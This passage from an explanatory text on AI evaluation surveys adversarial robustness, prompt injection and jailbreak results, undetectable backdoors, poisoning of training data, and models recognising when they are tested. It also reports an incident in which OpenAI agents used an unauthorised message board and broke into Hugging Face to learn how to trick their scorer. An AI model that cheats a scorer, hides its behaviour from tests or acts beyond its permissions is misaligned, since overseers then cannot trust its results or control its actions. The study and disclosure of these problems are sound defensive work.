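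The police had to make such a choice between lost leads and false matches. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned of the software's bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. After forces complained about losing leads, the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The test results had not changed in that month, and the chiefs could not have determined from them how many lost leads were worth accepting to prevent one false match.

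## Can resistance to deliberately altered inputs be measured or proved?

Most of the failures described so far happen by accident, but attackers look for failures deliberately. They can often make an image network give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

Let f(x) be the network's answer to an input x drawn from actual use, and y the right answer. A test set estimates the average-case error, while an attacker is interested in the worst-case error:

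Average-case error = Pr[f(x) ≠ y]

Worst-case error = Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here δ is the change to the input and ε is the largest size allowed for that change. Two common measures of the size of δ are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single brightness value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps.

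Random testing is very unlikely to find these changes. For example, a classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 brightness values in a tiny colour photograph by +1 or −1, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is positive. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, and the total for one photograph is 10. If we randomly move every value up or down by eight steps, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 1.7. It would fall below zero less than once in 100 million tries. But an attacker who knows the weights can move every value in the direction that lowers the total, and then needs less than one step per value to bring it below zero.

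Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can use the same calculation that developers use in training. They work out whether a small increase in each pixel, instead of each weight, would raise or lower the loss. Then they shift each pixel in the direction that raises it and repeat.

### Measuring robustness with attacks

A successful attack shows that the network fails on that input, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Accuracy under a known attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

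This upper bound has often been far too high. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image defences published at leading conferences. The original tests had often used fixed or weak attacks, whereas a real attacker can adapt to a defence. The most successful defence without a proof has been adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

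Researchers now compare image defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The table shows the leader in each category, as reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), with the accuracy of the best ordinary network for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Images and allowed change | Leader, unaltered images | Leader, under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
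|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. Even for these, an attack designed for a particular network might do better than AutoAttack.

### Language models

Attacks on language models come in two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, to make the model act against its user's interests.

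Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against these attacks, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences work by emphasising the user's own task in the prompt. A fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

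Deployed models did better in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to take a harmful action, usually while hiding it from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

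These are rates per attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 140 tries at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one. The number of successes rose steadily throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. An outsider would probably succeed less often, but someone with the same information might still find better attacks.

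More recent results vary widely. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs across models ended with the model compromised, with rates of 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's task success rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker could still disrupt its work without taking control. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but this was because a spending limit cut its runs short.

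Training can help a great deal against some attacks. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training small models to treat only marked parts of their input as instructions. The share of indirect attacks that one model resisted rose from 2.8% to 84.6%. Resistance to direct and multi-turn attacks roughly doubled but reached only 32% to 37%, since a user's own harmful request is a genuine instruction. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training automated attackers and using them for large-scale adversarial training. This should make models harder to attack, but testing them with more attacks still gives only an upper bound on robustness.

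### Proof by bounding each layer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an input can alter a network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network gets right and for which a verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

One approach calculates the range of values that each layer can produce. We can follow it by hand with weights from a small network in Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, treating one of its inner units as the output. The inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and there are three middle units:

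A = 4x₁ + x₂, B = −2x₂, C = x₂ − x₁

The network replaces any negative unit value with zero, then calculates 3A + 6B − 5C. For these inputs the result is −2. Suppose a negative result means "no obstacle", and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1 while keeping it between 0 and 1.

1. The inputs can range from 0 to 0.1 for x₁ and from 0.9 to 1 for x₂.
2. A must then be between 0.9 and 1.4, and C between 0.8 and 1. B is always negative, so it becomes zero.
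3. The output is at most 3 × 1.4 − 5 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Because 0.2 is positive, this calculation cannot rule out a successful attack. But it combines the largest A with the smallest C, which require different values of x₂. A more precise verifier tracks how the units depend on the inputs and finds that the output equals 17x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most −0.1, so the answer cannot change.

This was easy because each of the three units had the same sign for all allowed inputs. When a unit's sign can vary, the verifier can use a looser bound that covers both cases or examine each case separately. With k such units there may be 2ᵏ combinations, so proofs about large networks can take a long time. The best verifiers examine cases separately only where the looser bound isn't good enough.

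*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of these problems.

| Network's task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
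|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft on collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying tiny photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying tiny photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

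The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some ImageNet problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, and the vision transformers were hard despite being small. These figures also don't show how robust networks usually are, because several benchmarks excluded the easy cases. Still, large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

Verifiers can be wrong too. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one incorrect or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second without any penalties. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but most of the cases with known counterexamples had been removed from that set, so false proofs would probably go unnoticed. Many verifiers' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but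 computers round numbers, and rounding can change an answer that is very close to the boundary.

Ladner and colleagues also give certified accuracies for networks trained to make proofs easier. One CIFAR-10 network was right on 83.5% of unaltered images. With an L∞ limit of 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the network's accuracy under the best possible attack is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a similar network with a limit of 8/255, certified accuracy was only 35.5%. The top network on RobustBench had 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, but nobody knows how much a better attack would lower that figure.

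### Randomised smoothing

A second method of proof works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make many copies of an input and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer.

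Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change if the L2 size of the attacker's change is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −2.326. The radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

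The proof is based on the worst network that still answers A for 99% of the noisy copies. If there are two possible answers, this network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 0.5, the probability is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1 and 50% at 1.16. Beyond that distance, the majority answer could change.

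Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 95% confident that other answers have a probability of at most about 1%, which gives the radius of 1.16. If 100,000 copies all got the same answer, the radius would still be only about 2.0. Larger radii therefore usually need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a network with σ = 0.25 had an accuracy of 67%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

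### What does a certificate cover?

A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. An ImageNet picture typically has 150,528 brightness values, and an attacker who changed all of them equally could move each by less than one step out of 255 while staying within that radius. A light haze that raised every value by 50 steps would be a change about 65 times the certified radius.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises such limits as narrow and artificial because, in practice, inputs change through rain, fog or people altering a scene. A certificate for a photograph of an empty road doesn't apply once a scooter appears in the scene. Showing that a system can handle this kind of natural distribution shift requires other evidence.

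A certificate can guarantee the wrong behaviour. Suppose a smoothed classifier calls an X-ray healthy, with a certified radius of 1.16. A spot of 100 pixels that is 29 steps darker than its surroundings lies within that radius, so the classifier would still call the X-ray healthy if the spot appeared. If the spot were an early tumour, we would want the answer to change. Someone therefore has to decide whether the answer should stay the same, because the proof doesn't establish that.

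Some of the competition's problems involve more meaningful changes. In one set, the verifier had to prove that a network would still recognise an object if the camera moved. α,β-CROWN succeeded in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set used a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 cases, but the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the second network can generate.

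For sentences, the benchmark represents rewordings as lists of 30 numbers and defines a box that contains them. A proof covers every point in the box, but an attacker may find a rewording outside it, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence.

Proofs are more informative when the inputs are physical quantities. The collision network receives five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, so a verifier can check its advice over a whole range of flight conditions. With images, each certificate applies only to inputs close to one picture. Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore still a statistical estimate, with the same limits as any other test score.

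### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks on unaltered images with that of the best ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points across the four RobustBench categories. This gap overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also tend to have better designs. When the comparison was with ordinary networks of the same or a related design, the gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points.

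The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 is probably too high as well. Bunzel puts the leader in that category 20.2 points behind a related ordinary design, which implies that the ordinary network is 95.34% accurate, exactly the accuracy given for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. Another design from the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the leader would be less than six points behind it. The average gaps were between 4.0 and 14.0 points when only exact matches of design were counted.

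There is a theoretical reason to expect networks that resist altered images to be less accurate on unaltered ones. Suppose one strong cue in an image is right 90% of the time, while thousands of faint cues are right 99% of the time when combined. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can reverse all the faint cues but not the strong one. A network that uses the faint cues will be 99% accurate normally and fail under attack, while one that ignores them will be 90% accurate in both cases. It is less clear whether this trade-off is unavoidable with real photographs. People recognise objects accurately without being fooled by such tiny changes, so better training might remove much of the accuracy loss. The loss has shrunk since 2019 but hasn't disappeared.

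Whether a robust network's lower accuracy on unaltered images is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, then by the RobustBench table's figures, the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 will get more images right than the best ordinary network only if attackers alter more than about 7% of them. For ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Few cameras face attacks that often, but a robust network may still be the better choice at much lower rates if the errors an attacker causes do more harm than ordinary ones.

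## Can a model behave well on tests and badly elsewhere?

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model's training as well as its inputs. For example, they may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a secret trigger. The model then behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. A model that can tell a test from real use can also behave differently in tests without anyone having planted this behaviour. In either case, the test results may be accurate but still be a poor guide to what the model will do in real use.

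### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the accuracy is as promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell these approvals to the bank's customers.

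The paper proves that a dishonest trainer can undetectably produce a model that behaves well on tests and badly elsewhere. The theorem concerns classifiers with two possible answers, and its meaning depends on what the person examining the model can see.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find, by submitting inputs and reading the answers, even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given every weight and all the training data.

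| Guarantee | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| White-box | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard |
| White-box | Random networks with one hidden layer | The sparse principal component analysis problem is hard |

Digital signatures are codes that let a computer check who issued a website's certificate or a software update. Random Fourier features are an older technique that passes inputs through many randomly chosen waves and trains only the weights used to sum the results. Continuous Learning With Errors is the problem of finding a hidden repeating pattern in noisy data. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Sparse principal component analysis finds a hidden pattern that involves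 only a few of many variables.

More testing does not help. If a feasible number of random tests had a realistic chance of exposing the backdoor, random testing would be an efficient algorithm for finding an input where the two models differ, which the theorem rules out. Suppose one random test has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of exposing the backdoor, a level of security that cryptographers often aim for. Someone who ran a billion tests a second for a century would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of finding it.

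The rule of three still gives a valid bound on such a model's failure rate for ordinary applications, but the bound doesn't cover the altered applications that customers have paid for, on which the model can fail every time. Seeing some of these altered applications would not help the bank much either, because with the signature-based backdoor, even someone who has obtained altered inputs of their choice cannot produce a new one without the key.

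The theorem also limits proofs of robustness. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor. No efficient algorithm could distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one, yet it would have an adversarial example close to every input. An efficient, sound verifier must not certify the backdoored classifier, so it cannot reliably certify the robust one either.

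Each guarantee assumes that an underlying problem has no efficient algorithm, and it would no longer hold if someone found one. The white-box results cover only two simple kinds of model, so they don't prove that the weights of a large language model could hide a backdoor from every efficient examination. The black-box result is much more general, and it is the one that matters for a buyer who can only run tests.

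Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it, but each has limits. The bank could demand proof that the company ran an agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers the bank supplied. This is expensive, and it works only if the bank already knows which procedure it wants and needs the company only for computing power. The bank could train the model a little further itself, but the signature-based backdoors can survive that. It could also add random noise to every application, as in randomised smoothing. However, it would need to know how large the company's changes to an application can be, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it.

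### Poisoned training data

An attacker without access to the training process may still be able to influence the training data, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Adding documents to training data to change the resulting model is called data poisoning.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning a larger model would take more documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

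The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were needed. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test.

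Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. They also studied only simple behaviours, and harder ones might take more documents. 250 documents might also not be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. As defences, they suggest filtering the data before training, searching the finished model for backdoors, and continuing to train on clean data. In one experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, but the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

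*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors through the later stages of training in small models. When one set of prompts included the trigger, 4-billion-parameter models produced the planted output 1.1% of the time after the first stage and 12.5% after the last, although the second figure is very uncertain. Without the trigger, the rate after later training was at most 0.06%. Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor, then, and may strengthen it. But poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest models, and a different style of poisoned text had almost no effect on this test in the smaller models. These experiments don't demonstrate a complete attack with a few hundred documents on a large, fully trained assistant.

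### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve language models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

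The researchers summarised each model's scores as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random transcript from real use, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

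Some of this ability may come from features of the transcript collection. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of those from real use. The rest showed models working as agents, mostly on code. Labeling every chat a test and everything else real use would already give an AUROC of about 0.60.

Scores also depended on which model had written the transcript. Every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those by other models, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in a conversation did not remove this effect, which can change how models rank against one another. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for it. They also chose questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

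*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far models' scores for recognising tests depend on format. The best of 37 open models had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. When the researchers used prompts in which real requests could look like exam questions and test questions could look casual, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at recognising tests did no better than guessing. They had mostly been recognising the style of an exam. That is a weaker ability than understanding the purpose of a conversation, but it could mislead testers just as badly if a model is more careful with anything that looks like an exam.

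EvalDetectBench measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't measure whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

If a model did behave better when it recognised a test, even imperfect recognition would distort the results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Suppose also that it behaves perfectly in every conversation it classifies as a test and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, while users would experience 8%.

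### Does awareness change behaviour?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, did this in one experiment by adding a note to every prompt. The measured bias fell in almost all the models.

A note in the prompt saying that a model is being tested can change its behaviour, but the mention of a test may not be the cause. Nayan and colleagues gave harmful requests to 35 models and found that they complied with 18.0% on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Perhaps any reminder that the answer has consequences makes a model more cautious. If so, an experiment that only compares prompts with and without a test note will overstate the difference between behaviour in tests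 and in real use.

Other researchers run steering experiments, in which they find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that this changes safety-related behaviour, though the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) also found that models often behave more safely in runs where they mention being tested, and Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on how evaluations work can raise its safety scores even if it never mentions a test.

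By contrast, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed statements about being tested in the written reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the final answers, according to Donnelly and colleagues. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changed two small models and also found no sign of an effect, since the models changed as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

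These findings may conflict less than they seem, because changing what a model writes is different from changing its internal activity. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did both kinds of analysis on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They identified 5,000 neurons whose activity differed when the model was writing about being tested, and held each at the level usual for other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and also refused fewer harmful requests. But the loss of those mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, which fits the small effects Knecht and colleagues found.

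About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusing. Steering experiments have the same problem, since steering a model away from "this is a test" may also steer it away from "I should refuse". The rest of the fall could reflect awareness that the model does not put into words, but Feng and colleagues studied this split in only one model.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a study of robot control, gave six unaltered models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as emptying leftover bleach into a beaker that held acid. In some versions the model gave a single answer, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when its written reasoning seemed to raise the possibility of a test, and in 39% of cases otherwise. The difference went in the same direction for the other two open models.

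Part of this gap may come from the type of task. Across the models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer cases and 6% of step-by-step ones. Across all six models, unsafe actions were also less common in single-answer cases (21%) than in step-by-step ones (43%). Even if suspicion had no effect, the different mix of tasks would produce unsafe rates of about 24% with suspicion and 29% without it. The mix could explain more of DeepSeek's gap, because its behaviour differed more between chat and robot control than the average model's did.

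Alt also doubts that awareness of being tested had a systematic influence. In one case, DeepSeek wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then concluded that it was probably expected to pour the chemicals together, and did so. Recognising a test makes a model safer only if it also guesses correctly what the testers want.

The evidence suggests that evaluation awareness can change some models' behaviour, but it doesn't support a general correction to test results. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of how models recognise tests, how they react to them and how steerable they are, and found that only one of 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model's AUROC on EvalDetectBench is therefore a poor basis for estimating how inflated its safety scores are.

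### An assessment that an evaluator declined to give

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, and gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests.

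This decision was sensible if Apollo could not rule out that an unsafe model would also have passed. If an unsafe model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, Kaur's likelihood ratio for a clean result is 1, so the result is no evidence of safety.

How often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how often it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of them, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. The unprompted mentions alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested. Researchers are trying to detect unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity,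 but no existing method did so reliably in the experiments of Donnelly and colleagues.

Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested when it got stuck during training, for instance on an empty database or a false theorem it had to prove. Fixing such faults removes one clue. Alt put one or two routine tasks before each dangerous one, because models in early versions of the test often became suspicious when the dangerous task came first. Starting from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, removes many of the artificial features of a written test. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators also publish how easily models recognise each test, so that readers can judge how much to rely on its results.

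### Agents that studied their scorer

Models may behave badly even when they know they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

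About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that their most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources.

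The agents had already found a general way to cheat. They wrongly concluded from a paper about the evaluation that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and many then tried to make their cheating look legitimate. The investigators found few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. This conclusion rests on about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week, and on written reasoning that may not fully reflect why the agents acted as they did. The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, leaving out questions such as how well the safeguards had worked.

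The agents behaved worse than the task required because they were aware of the evaluation, whereas Apollo was concerned that awareness might make a model look better than it is. Testers therefore cannot assume that awareness always biases results in the same direction, or that it affects every measurement in the same way. Successful cheating would have raised the agents' cybersecurity skill scores, while the attack showed that they were willing to break rules, which those scores were not designed to measure.

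## Does knowing how a model reaches its answers give reason to trust it?

Tests show only how a model behaves, so they can miss a backdoor, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If people could see how a model reaches its answers, they might find such problems without having to trigger them. They might also gain intrinsic trust, which comes from finding that a model's real reasoning is sound. The table lists four sources of information about that reasoning.

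| Source | What it shows | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | The complete rule | Every step from input to answer |
| An explanation produced afterwards | An estimate of which inputs mattered | Whether the model responds to a sensible part of the input |
| A language model's written reasoning | Text the model writes before its answer | Whether the stated steps make sense |
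| Mechanistic interpretability | Parts of the network and their effects | Whether changing a part changes the output as predicted |

A readable model is its own explanation, but with the other three, someone also has to show that the explanation matches what the model does.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules predicted reoffending about as accurately. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone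 else.

A defendant can check this prediction without a computer, and can object that the first rule flags young men who have no criminal record. A judge can see that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can adjust for that. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, but Rudin says many judges may not know this.

Short rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

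### Can reliability replace understanding?

Rudin's case depends on two premises. One is that using a readable model usually sacrifices little accuracy. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, she found that different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped more, because they exposed errors in the data that the team could correct. But Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age. For images, she says only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. Nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does. The premise is therefore strong for bail decisions but much weaker for the tasks where deep learning has the biggest advantage.

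Rudin's other premise is that explanations of opaque models must sometimes be wrong. If a simple explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%. Even when it matches the model's output, it may rely on different factors. Rudin criticises ProPublica for concluding that COMPAS used race because ProPublica's own approximation of COMPAS did. COMPAS might have relied only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

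This is a good objection to explanations that imitate a whole model, but a statement about a model can be exact without being complete. For example, a robustness certificate is exact but covers only small changes to one input.

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models in 2019 by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody can fully explain why lithium steadies mood. London argued that doctors often have to act without knowing how a treatment works, and that good evidence of results can justify doing so. He concluded that they may reasonably prefer an accurate opaque model to a less accurate interpretable one. Durán and Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021, arguing that people can justifiably believe the output of a reliable process, and that validation, robustness analysis,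 a record of past use and expert knowledge can provide evidence of reliability.

A case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 suggests that this argument fails when a model has proved reliable only under test conditions. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one that people could read contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network scored better on the test set and could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. If a hospital had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the intensive care that had kept asthma patients alive.

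A larger test set from the same records would have confirmed the dangerous rule. A trial in which doctors used the model for some randomly chosen patients and not for others could have revealed the problem. Trials like this provide the evidence for drugs, so the comparison with drugs justifies relying on an opaque model after good results in such a trial, but not after a good test score. Durán and Jongsma already list requirements beyond a test score.

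Even after a trial, a network differs from a drug such as aspirin, because aspirin tablets are the same everywhere, while a network may be used with a new camera or changed by a software update. Drug trials miss very rare side effects, and similarly, a trial of a car's vision system could not establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that businesses avoid AI in some safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its errors, and that better interpretability could help set them.

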